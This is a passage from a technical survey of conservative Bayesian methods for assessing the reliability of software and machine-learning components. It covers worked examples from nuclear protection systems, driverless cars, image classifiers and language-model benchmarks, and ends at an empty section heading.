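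Assessors did this informally when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that the software-based protection system first had to meet a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. Experts could not agree that the quality of the development process, the tests and the code analysis justified enough confidence in that figure. Regulators accepted 10⁻³ after a review of the whole plant found it sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The extensive statistical tests that supported 10⁻³ came only after licensing. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that experts who were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴ could treat 10⁻³ as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this inference is valid.

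### From doubt about a claim to a chance of failure

Suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − x that the failure probability p is at most y, and can say nothing more. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of p over the assessor's beliefs. That average is largest if p equals y whenever the claim is true and equals 1 whenever it is false:

$$y(1-x) + 1\cdot x \;=\; x + y - xy$$

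The doubt x counts in full because the assessor has not ruled out that a component that does not meet the claim fails every time. With 99% confidence in a limit of 10⁻⁴, the chance of failure could be as high as 1.01%. A stricter limit hardly helps, since 99% confidence in 10⁻⁹ still leaves a chance of failure of up to about 1%. To conclude from a 10⁻⁴ claim that the chance of failure is at most 10⁻³, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the claim, which few people could defend from design evidence alone.

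A few failure-free tests greatly reduce the worst-case chance of failure, because a component that always fails would fail the first one. After such tests, the least favourable prior moves the doubt from a failure probability of 1 to a lower value that could plausibly have survived them. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an assessor who is 99% confident before testing that the chance of failure is at most 0.05%. The worst-case chance of failure is 1.05% before testing and 0.057% after only 50 failure-free demands. It never falls below 0.05%, however many demands succeed, because the assessor has expressed no belief about smaller values.

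### What a complete prior assumes

An assessor could avoid these extremes by specifying a full probability distribution for p, such as a Beta distribution from the previous section. But experts find it hard to give even one or two points on such a curve, and Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a curve for convenience adds unjustified assumptions.

An assessor who is 90% confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000 might use the distribution Beta(1, 23,025), which fits this belief exactly. That distribution puts the chance that p exceeds 1 in 1,000 at about one in ten billion, so the assessor could claim that p is at most 1 in 1,000 with far more than 95% confidence without running any tests. Yet the original belief left a 10% chance that p exceeds 1 in 10,000 and included no view on how far above that p might be. The near-certainty comes entirely from the shape of the distribution, and a test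 record with few or no failures does little to correct it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) replaces the single prior curve with every prior consistent with a few beliefs the assessor can justify, such as 90% confidence that a target is met. It updates each prior with the test results and gives the least favourable posterior. An assessor who accepts the same beliefs and the same model of the tests cannot reach a worse conclusion, whatever else they think about p.

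For a record without failures, the worst case has a simple formula. Let θ be the prior confidence that p is at most a target ε, and let b be the limit the assessor wants to claim, which is looser than ε. A run of n failure-free demands multiplies the weight of each possible value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, so it favours small values. Every admissible prior puts probability θ on values up to ε. The tests reward this share least if all of it sits at ε. The remaining 1 − θ does most harm if it counts against the claim and still survives the tests as well as possible, which puts it just above b. The posterior confidence in the claim is therefore at least

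$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The prior odds in favour of the claim are θ/(1 − θ), and each demand without a failure multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − b). To reach a confidence c, the assessor needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-b}}$$

If we are 90% confident before testing that a component fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, the odds start at 9 to 1. To be 95% confident that it meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, we need odds of 19 to 1. Each failure-free demand raises the odds by about 0.09%, so 830 such demands are enough, compared with 2,995 for the classical bound. The size of this reduction in testing depends on the prior belief.

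| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Not used (classical bound) | 2,995 |

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires more tests than the classical method when prior confidence is below about 56%, or when the claimed limit is close to the target. For example, even with 90% prior confidence, supporting a limit of 1.2 failures per 10,000 demands takes about 37,400 failure-free demands, compared with about 25,000 by the classical method.

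CBI guarantees no more than the original 90% confidence in the target of 1 in 10,000, however many demands the component handles without failure. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the target and 10% just above it, and testing cannot distinguish the two. The classical bound reaches 95% confidence after 29,956 failure-free demands, but that is not the probability that this component meets the target. The previous section's 1,000 submitted components, 990 of them just above the limit, are an example of the kind of population CBI guards against. CBI gives no guarantee for limits stricter than the target.

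An assessor who needs more must justify a further belief. Suppose the 90% includes a 50% chance that p is at most 1 in 100,000. Half of the probability then lies far enough below the target for the tests to distinguish it from values near the target, and about 12,200 failure-free demands give 95% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor instead gives a 50% chance that the component never fails, about 11,000 are enough. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable with a belief that the system may never fail, since people estimate very small probabilities poorly but can argue that a simple, formally verified system may be completely correct. That argument rarely suits a learned component. In their study of the driverless car's safety monitor, Salako and Muhammad assume that a classifier's failure probability has a lower bound above zero. They cite an evaluation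 of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. The argument for possible perfection is more useful for the simple, conventionally programmed safety systems around a learned component.

The floor is essential once a test fails. If p could be zero, the worst prior would put the whole 90% there. A single failure would rule out p = 0, and no later test results could restore any confidence. With a floor, the worst prior puts the 90% at the floor, where a failure is very unlikely but still possible. In the running example, one failure raises the number of demands required from 830 to about 7,660 if the floor is one in a million, and to about 14,600 if it is one in a billion. The classical requirement with one failure is about 4,740.

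### Driverless cars with prior evidence

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND calculation of how many miles without a death would show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. They supposed that a company aims for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. They also assumed a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre or engine could fail even with perfect software. If the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the cars meet the aim, 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million miles under the classical method. If the assessor is only 10% confident beforehand, it takes 476 million miles.

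A 90% prior belief that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver is very strong, and the result depends on how well that belief is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a safety subsystem that works without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods. The assessor would then estimate the fraction of similar systems, similarly verified, that later proved free of safety faults, and lower it to allow for doubtful data. Simulated driving without failures could strengthen the belief. The belief would then rest mainly on a component with a longer engineering history, rather than on the learned driving software, about which little prior evidence exists. However, the argument covers only the dangers that the subsystem can detect and avert.

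The saving disappears after one death. With the same beliefs, CBI then requires about 1.56 billion miles, more than five times the total Waymo had driven by September 2026, while the classical method requires about 435 million. Much of the difference comes from the assumed floor. If the floor were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, CBI would require about 920 million miles. Nobody can measure rates that low by driving, so an assessor whose record includes a failure should show how the result changes with the floor.

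Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap for a long record with many deaths. After 43 deaths, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 6.4 billion miles to show a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, and one using CBI needs 79 billion. They defend the larger number as the result of keeping unjustified optimism out of the prior. The larger number is also a reason to state more detailed beliefs before the record becomes long, since one prior confidence and one floor describe very little of what a company knows about its cars.

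### Any number of beliefs, and a choice of question

For years researchers solved each CBI problem separately. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for an assessor who divides the possible values of p into any number of intervals and assigns a probability to each. The solution gives the lowest probability that the component will handle the next m demands correctly, given its past successes and failures. The least favourable prior puts each interval's probability at a single point. Most of these points are interval endpoints, and a computer can quickly find the others by solving an equation.

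In their main example, Salako and Muhammad measure how much the shape of the uniform prior contributes. Under that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also pass. They then keep only the probabilities that the prior assigns to three intervals and drop its shape within them. Reaching the same conclusion then takes between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where they draw the boundaries. For two other claims that the uniform prior also supports after 4,602 demands, the requirement reaches 52,000. As the intervals narrow, the result converges to that of the complete prior. The detailed shape of the uniform prior therefore saves about nine tenths of the testing here, even though that prior may seem to express ignorance.

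The worst prior also depends on the question. In the running example, the prior that gives the highest expected failure rate after 100 failure-free demands puts the 10% doubt at a failure probability of about 1%. Using that prior to judge the claim of 1 in 1,000 gives a posterior confidence of 96%, because a component that bad would probably have failed during those demands. The worst prior for this claim puts the doubt just above 1 in 1,000 and gives only 91%. An assessor who uses the same pessimistic prior for every question can therefore be too optimistic about some of them.

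### Gaining confidence by deploying in stages

A company that releases a component gradually will want to know the chance that it gets through the next m demands without failing. The guaranteed chances below assume the same belief as before, 90% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most 1 in 10,000.

| Failure-free demands so far | Next 100 without failure | Next 1,000 without failure |
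|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.1% | 81.4% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 98.6% | 88.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.1% |

A short first stage of operation exposes few users and quickly rules out the worst possibilities. Its record then supports a longer stage. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this idea for driverless cars. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the company ties each stage to a conservative lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period, the "confidence horizon". This limits the risk while evidence is scarce, and safe operation then tightens the predictions.

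The figures in the table cannot exceed 99.0% and 90.5%, the chances for a component exactly at its target, however long the record. The first stage rests on prior belief alone, so the company has to either accept an 11% worst-case chance of at least one failure in the first 100 demands or find more evidence beforehand. The stages form a single record only if the component and its use stay the same throughout.

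### When the new version is thought to be better

Components and their uses change, and regulators often accept a new system by comparing it with an old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety "at least equivalent". An assessor might turn such a comparison into a prior for the new system by reusing the distribution that describes the old system's failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this prior is optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse than the old one.

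For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system fails once in 10,000 demands and a 10% chance that it fails once in 10. The new version leaves a good system as it was and turns a bad one into one that fails once in 1,000, so it is certainly no worse. The new version then handles 100 test demands without a failure. If the assessor uses the old distribution for the new version, the tests all but rule out the bad case, and the expected failure rate is 1.0 in 10,000. But the improvement would have turned a bad system into one that usually passes 100 tests, so the correct figure for the new version is 1.8 in 10,000.

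The effect is about as large for smooth distributions. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a Beta distribution with a mean of about 1 in 1,000 describes the old system's failure rate, and the new system is certainly no worse. After 10,000 failure-free demands on the new system, using the old system's distribution as the prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.83 in 10,000. The worst case consistent with the stated beliefs is 1.38 in 10,000, two thirds higher.

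Any doubt about the improvement raises the worst-case probability of failure. With a slightly different Beta distribution, the worst case after 10,000 failure-free demands is 1.6 in 10,000 for an assessor who is 99% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, and 2.6 in 10,000 for one who is 90% confident. More tests would not bring the second figure below about 1.05 in 10,000, because the old system had a 10% chance of being better than that and, under the worst prior, the new system is worse in exactly those cases.

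A repair during testing raises the same question on a smaller scale. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that when a test fails and the developers fix the fault, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, count the failure and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. With the uniform prior and the 99% claim about the next 46 demands, Salako and Muhammad list a total of 9,229 demands when one demand fails. Restarting requires at most 9,204, because the failure must have occurred by the 4,602nd demand and another 4,602 must then succeed.

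### What supports a claim of improvement

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines which facts justify saying that situation B is no worse than situation A, where the two may be versions of a system or environments of use. The strongest case is adding an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only prevent unsafe outcomes, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would also fail, so p cannot rise. Fixing a known fault is weaker evidence because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The assessor can estimate this doubt from how often similar repairs have made things worse. Better development methods are weaker still, because they improve systems in general but can still produce an unusually poor one.

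Retraining a learned component fits none of these cases well. A retrained classifier may fail on images that its predecessor handled correctly, and retraining usually changes much more of the component's behaviour than repairing one fault does. The most relevant evidence is probably the developer's record of how often retraining has made components less reliable in use.

A calculation can sometimes justify applying test results to a different environment. Suppose demands fall into types, each with its own failure probability, and the types that fail most often make up a larger share of the tests than of real use. If the demands within each type are the same as in real use, the failure rate in the tests is at least as high as in use. Tests without failures then support a reliability claim about the easier conditions of real use. The argument fails if the assessor has misjudged which types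 fail most often, or if a defect in the software that generates the tests has changed the demands within a type.

CBI combines such a claim with the old record. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, and holds only the one belief about a target, the old and new demands can be added together. The previous section allowed this pooling when no update had made the system worse. If the assessor is less than certain, the old record counts for less, and the discount behaves oddly. The table applies Zhao and colleagues' formula to the running example, assuming the assessor is 90% confident that the old version's failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 and 99% confident that the new version is no worse.

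| Failure-free demands on the old version | Failure-free demands the new version needs for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 950 |
| 830 | 240 |
| 1,200 to 15,400 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 3,840 |

If the improvement were certain, the old record of 830 demands would have been enough on its own, so a 1% doubt adds about 240 tests. In Zhao and colleagues' vehicle study, the same doubt adds 19 million miles to 69 million, and a 20% doubt adds about 170 million.

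In the last row, a better record for the old version makes the new one harder to accept. This seems absurd, but it happens because the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that the old version was exceptionally good and the change made it worse. The worst prior puts the 1% doubt on the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just above the limit. A very long clean record makes that combination more probable, because an almost perfect system would produce such a record. Such a decline is a real possibility when a company replaces a mature system, but in other cases the result only shows that the stated beliefs are incomplete.

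Salako and colleagues compared several ways of stating the improvement more exactly. An assessor may be 95% confident that the new version is no worse, or 95% confident both that it is no worse and that the old version already met the required limit. The assessor may instead have 95% confidence in the improvement within each of several ranges of the old version's failure probability. These statements lead to different amounts of required testing, and which one needs the least depends on the length of the old version's record. With all of them, the number of tests required eventually rises as that record grows. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to pick whichever statement gives the most favourable answer.

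### Moving to a new environment

The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car with a clean record from autumn and winter that will operate in the same city in spring and summer. They argue that existing practice tends to either reuse such evidence in full or discard it. For each season, they assume 80% prior confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios. They also assume 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.

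The discount in their method comes from the 90% confidence, not from an explicit weight on each winter scenario. They support the 90% by comparing how often adverse scenarios occur, which is 14% of the time in winter and 9% in summer. That comparison makes the claim plausible, but there is no formula for calculating the 90% from those two percentages. The comparison also supports the claim only if the car's failures are concentrated in the scenarios that the assessor has classed as adverse.

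Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones guarantee 89.9% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the summer. The guarantee can be no higher than 84.7%, because one prior that satisfies all their conditions gives that figure. The 200 summer scenarios alone guarantee 82.7%, so the 1,000 winter scenarios add at most two percentage points, as much as about 160 more summer scenarios would. A longer winter record can even lower the guarantee, whereas the paper suggests that the benefit levels off. After 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the same kind of prior gives less than 76%, for the same reason that the last row of the table above looked absurd.

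### Popov's objection

All the calculations so far use a single failure probability for all of a component's use. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) argues that this makes CBI less cautious than it looks. Popov's alternative divides driving into operating conditions, such as motorway or city and sun or rain. Each condition has its own accident rate and share of the miles, and the assessor is uncertain about both.

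In Popov's example, which he calls contrived, five cars drive 500 miles in total without an accident. Under the prior, the expected share of miles in the hardest of five conditions is 10%, but the cars drive 127 of the 500 miles there, which raises the expected share to about 23%. The clean record lowers the expected accident rate in that condition from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000 miles. The larger share of miles in that condition outweighs this, so the expected rate over all conditions rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles.

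An assessor who records only the 500-mile total cannot see this. The table compares the two approaches for three limits on the accident probability per mile. For each limit, the only prior belief used in CBI is the detailed model's prior confidence, so a clean record leaves that confidence unchanged.

| Claimed limit | CBI after 500 clean miles | Detailed model after 500 clean miles |
|---|---|---|
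| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 82.1% | 76.3% |

Popov reports higher CBI figures, 53.6% and 92.6%, for the two looser limits, but these combine the prior confidence in those limits with a target of 1 in 1,000, to which that confidence does not apply. The objection still holds after this is corrected, because the supposedly conservative method gives higher confidence than the detailed model in every row.

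Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI guarantees only the worst result among all priors that fit the stated beliefs, given one model of how failures occur and one set of observations. Popov's detailed model describes the failures differently and uses more information about the miles, so the guarantee does not extend to it. If the CBI analysis had included the operating conditions, its result would have been at least as cautious as Popov's. Salako and Muhammad find the same problem when a log omits which type of failure occurred, and show that an assessor can stay conservative by taking the worst result over every way of filling in the missing detail.

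The reply is correct, but in practice someone who has only a total mileage cannot tell whether the missing detail would have lowered the confidence, and the word "conservative" may discourage them from asking. However, Popov's example gives a pessimistic result only because it treats where the cars drove as evidence of where they will drive. If the shares of the five conditions stayed at their prior values, the expected accident rate would fall to 1.95 per 1,000 miles. The warning therefore applies if the 500 miles were ordinary customer trips, but not if engineers deliberately chose hard routes.

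Popov also objects that failures reduce CBI's confidence too much. With two accidents in the 500 miles, confidence in the limit of 1 in 1,000 drops from 2.8% to about 0.0001% under CBI, but hardly changes under the detailed model. CBI's drop is so large because the assessor has stated only one prior confidence and a floor of 1 in 100,000. Stating more beliefs would make it smaller, if the assessor can justify them. Separate records for each operating condition would provide some of the evidence for those beliefs. They would also let an assessor apply the results to a new city by changing the share of each condition, and test further only in the conditions with little data.

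## Matching the tests to real use

Because a failure probability is an average over the demands of a particular use, an assessor can sort those demands into situations, such as clear daylight and fog, and write it as

$$p = \sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

where $w_s$ is the share of demands that fall in situation s and $p_s$ is the failure probability there. If only the mix of situations changes, the assessor can put in the new shares and recalculate p without further tests.

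*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that mislabels 5% of cat pictures and 15% of dog pictures. Two testers each try it on 1,000 pictures, one using mostly cats and the other mostly dogs.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 6% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 14% |
| Same proportions as in Germany | 429 | 571 | 9.3% |

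The classifier is the same in every row. Both testers can still get 9.3% from their own results by giving dogs a weight of 3/7 and cats 4/7, the proportions in Germany. This *reweighting* makes the estimate less precise. The first tester has only 100 dog pictures, which now carry 43% of the weight, so the 1,000 pictures give an estimate about as precise as 330 pictures in the German proportions would.

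Reweighting also assumes that the test pictures within each group resemble those in use. If all the dogs in the test pictures are Labradors, the results reveal little about how the component handles poodles. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the situations until the component is about equally likely to fail on every case within each one. Zhao points out that weights cannot replace observations from situations that nobody tested.

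A component can meet a limit on p and still fail some people too often. Wiesbrock describes a detector for trains that may miss a person on the track at most once in 10⁸ cases. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in 10¹⁰ cases and people with dark skin twice in 10⁸, and the two groups are equally common. The average is about one in 10⁸, but people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. A claim meant to protect everyone has to bound the failure rate for each group separately.

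### What one neglected situation does to the bound

Suppose that no test failed, and that $n_s$ of the tests took place in situation s. When failures are rare, the chance of such a record is about $e^{-\sum n_s p_s}$, so we can say with 95% confidence that $\sum n_s p_s$ is at most 3. The highest overall rate within this limit puts all the failures in the situation with the fewest tests relative to its share of use:

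$$p_U \approx 3\,\max_s \frac{w_s}{n_s}$$

If the tests follow the profile, every ratio equals 1/n and the bound is 3/n, as before. But if the driverless car's monitor passes 10,000 tests and only 100 of them are in fog, which makes up 10% of its use, the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.03%. Another 100,000 tests in dry weather would not lower it.

Uncertainty about the shares raises the bound further. An assessor who knows only that fog makes up between 5% and 15% of use has to assume 15%, which gives a bound of 0.45%. An untested situation adds its whole share to the bound, since the component might always fail there.

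### Dividing the input space into small cells

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues divided the space of a classifier's possible inputs much more finely, into tiny cells. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed the method for images and robots. To their knowledge, the method was the first to combine how often inputs occur in use with evidence of robustness, meaning how reliably the classifier still gives the right answer after small changes to an input.

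The main illustration uses points on a square, each belonging to one of two classes that could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so cells with sides of 0.004 should each contain only one true class. The square has 62,500 of these cells. The method uses *kernel density estimation*, which needs no labels, to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. It places a small hill of probability on every observed point and adds the hills together.

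The method then draws random points within each cell and counts how many the classifier gets wrong. It takes the cell's true label from the labelled data there or, if the cell is empty, uses the label the classifier gives most often in that cell. To be cautious, it assigns a failure rate of 1 to any cell that contains data from both classes. Finally, it multiplies each cell's failure rate by the cell's share of use and adds up the results.

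Zhao and colleagues tried this on three sets of points and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects).

| Data | Errors on ordinary test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main illustration | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
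| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the main illustration, weighting by use raises the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the classifier makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. The weighted rate is still only about a quarter of the ordinary test error. If the test points also follow the profile, both numbers estimate the same probability, and the test error does so with fewer assumptions. Much of the gap may come from labeling empty cells by the classifier's own majority vote. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the label is wrong too, and the method counts no failures there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption if such regions exist.

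The stated confidence is also too high. Both papers give a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899% for the main illustration, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That bound follows from their formula only if the column they label as variance contains standard deviations. If it contains variances, the bound is 0.88%. The calculation also treats errors in the cells' shares as independent, but kernel density estimation uses the same data points for neighbouring cells, so their errors tend to rise and fall together.

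Images have far too many cells to evaluate them all. Dividing each pixel's brightness into three ranges would split the 28-by-28-pixel images of MNIST into about 10³⁷⁴ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They evaluate only the most frequent cells in the compressed space, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They suggest giving the remaining cells either a failure rate of 1 or the average rate of the evaluated cells. If the evaluated cells cover 99% of use, assuming a rate of 1 for the rest makes the overall estimate at least 1%. Using the average can give a lower estimate, but that estimate is justified only if rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

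Dong and colleagues instead randomly sample small regions around existing images and weight each region by its estimated frequency. This can count frequency twice, because a collection that follows the profile already contains more of the common kinds of image. If two equally large regions of the input space receive 90% and 10% of use, weighting by frequency again would change those shares to about 99% and 1%.

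### Why near-identical inputs can get different results

Two photographs that look the same to a person can differ slightly in thousands of pixel values. The boundary a model learns between classes may pass very close to one of the photographs, so a tiny change can put the image in a different class. Language models have a similar weakness. A programmer can make a calculator ignore the spaces in a sum, as Zhao notes, but no such rule guarantees that a language model treats two wordings of a request alike. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points.

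A profile that lists tasks does not include this variation. To add it, let K(x | d) be the probability that a user expresses task d as the exact input x. The failure probability becomes

$$p = \sum_d \pi(d) \sum_x K(x \mid d)\,F(x)$$

Suppose the makers of a customer-support model test it on one carefully written version of each task and find that it fails 2% of the time. If 40% of customers write that way, and the model fails on 6% of messages from the rest, its failure rate in use is 4.4%. Testers who draw real messages at random can estimate this rate directly, because their sample already includes the different wordings. Zhao warns against also correcting such a sample for robustness, since that would count the same failures twice.

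Much research on robustness looks for any small change that makes a component fail, but reliability depends on how often such changes occur in use. The cell method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. This may suit random sensor noise, but changes in lighting follow their own patterns. Where nobody knows how users' inputs vary, Zhao suggests taking the worst result over a set of plausible patterns.

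### A separate estimate for each driving situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses much larger divisions, which engineers can describe in words. The assessor chooses conditions such as weather and time of day, and each combination of these is a situation. Each situation has its own Beta distribution, which starts uniform and changes with the successes and failures recorded there. The overall estimate weights these distributions by how often the situations occur.

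To test the method, Herd and colleagues trained a YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day. They then counted how many of the people in the collection's 10,000 validation images the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
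| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

These rates give a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as one standing in front of the car, so they do not measure how often the car would hit someone. They do show that the detector is much worse in foggy twilight, which cannot be seen from the pooled figure of 65.3%. Even with only 22 people in that condition, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 10% to 44%, well below the rate in clear daylight. Herd and colleagues class the foggy case as one where detection appears adequate but remains uncertain, which they say would justify either restricting the detector's use in such conditions or giving priority to collecting data and testing there. Because the data already show that detection is poor in foggy twilight, they also justify improving the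 detector.

We can use these figures to see what contributes most to the uncertainty for a particular route. Suppose that 10% of the people along a coastal road appear in foggy twilight and the rest in clear daylight. The expected detection rate is 61%. With w for the share of foggy twilight, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two rates, the variance of the overall rate is approximately

$$w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1) + (1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_2) + (p_1-p_2)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$$

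The 22 people in fog contribute a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and the 4,242 in clear daylight contribute 0.7, although they carry nine times the weight. If fog's 10% share has a standard error of 2.5 points, it contributes a further 1.0. Collecting more images in clear daylight would therefore reduce the error least. An error in the shares matters only to the extent that the failure rates in the two conditions differ.

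Herd and colleagues report that their combined estimate contains 21 times as much uncertainty as the pooled one. They use *subjective logic*, a method of calculating with beliefs in which uncertainty is inversely proportional to the amount of evidence. The combined estimate is therefore as uncertain as one based on about 1,150 observations, rather than the actual 24,650, and its interval is 4.6 times as wide. They conclude that the pooled estimate may understate the uncertainty. However, if the observations were an independent random sample of the intended use, the narrow pooled interval would be correct even though the situations differ, because the sample would contain them in the right proportions. Most of the extra uncertainty would then come from the rules for combining beliefs. The better reason for keeping separate records is that the mix of situations on the road may differ from the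 mix in the images.

A car sometimes cannot be sure which situation it is in. If it estimates a 20% chance of fog when the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.2 of a failure to the record for fog and 0.8 to the record for clear weather. This ignores that a miss is itself evidence of fog. If the detector misses 10% of people in fog and 1% in clear weather, Bayes' rule gives a 71% chance that the miss happened in fog. Splitting failures by the original 20% therefore makes the failure rates in fog and clear weather look closer than they are. Herd and colleagues' main experiments took the situation as known, so they do not show how large this error would be in practice.

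### Language-model tasks in a hierarchy

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose HIP-LLM, a similar calculation for language models. They divide a model's tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into several kinds of task. Every task starts in a new chat, so earlier conversations do not affect it.

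The kinds of task within a domain share a prior distribution, on the assumption that a model's skill at one says something about its skill at the others. The method estimates the prior's mean μ and its strength ν, expressed as a number of imaginary observations. If the model gets C of N tasks of one kind right, its expected success rate for given values of μ and ν is

$$\frac{C+\mu\nu}{N+\nu}$$

Using a prior gives a more stable estimate for a kind of task with few tests, but the estimate is too optimistic if that kind is unusually hard. For example, if the component gets 11 out of 20 tests right, a prior with a mean of 85% and the weight of 50 tests raises the estimate from 55% to 76%.

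Assessors rarely know which prior to choose, so HIP-LLM repeats the calculation for a range of priors and reports the resulting range of posterior distributions. The range of priors also has to be chosen carefully, because the one Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest for an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90% includes priors with an expected success rate of 67%. The final step multiplies the success rate for each kind of task by that task's share of use and adds up the results.

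Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two sets of coding tasks and two sets of reading comprehension questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H. When they varied the assumed mix of these two kinds of question, the inferred reliability of GPT-4o changed greatly and that of Sonnet 4.5 only slightly. Applying the weighted sum directly to the scores gives the following success rates.

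| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

When most questions come from BoolQ, the two models seem almost equally reliable, but when most come from RACE-H, GPT-4o fails nearly three times as often as Sonnet. The difference is larger for a series of tasks. GPT-4o's chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly falls from 26% in the first row to 0.5% in the last, while Sonnet's falls from 33% to 19%.

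None of these mixes came from actual use. In the main experiments, the shares are proportional to dataset size, which gives reasoning 85% of the weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that these shares only illustrate the method and are not suitable for real deployments.

They also simulated a system whose true success rate was 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 tasks of each kind, a simple Bayesian estimate was off by 1.3 percentage points when it weighted the kinds of task by dataset size, and by 0.8 when it weighted them by their true shares. With ten times as many tasks, the errors were 0.5 and 0.7, so using the true shares gave no advantage. In this larger simulation, two of the ranges reported for HIP-LLM's median lie entirely below the 90% intervals that should contain them, so at least some of the numbers must be wrong. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that HIP-LLM is more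 accurate than simpler methods. The scores on the two reading tests are better evidence for modelling the mix of tasks explicitly.

### Estimating the shares

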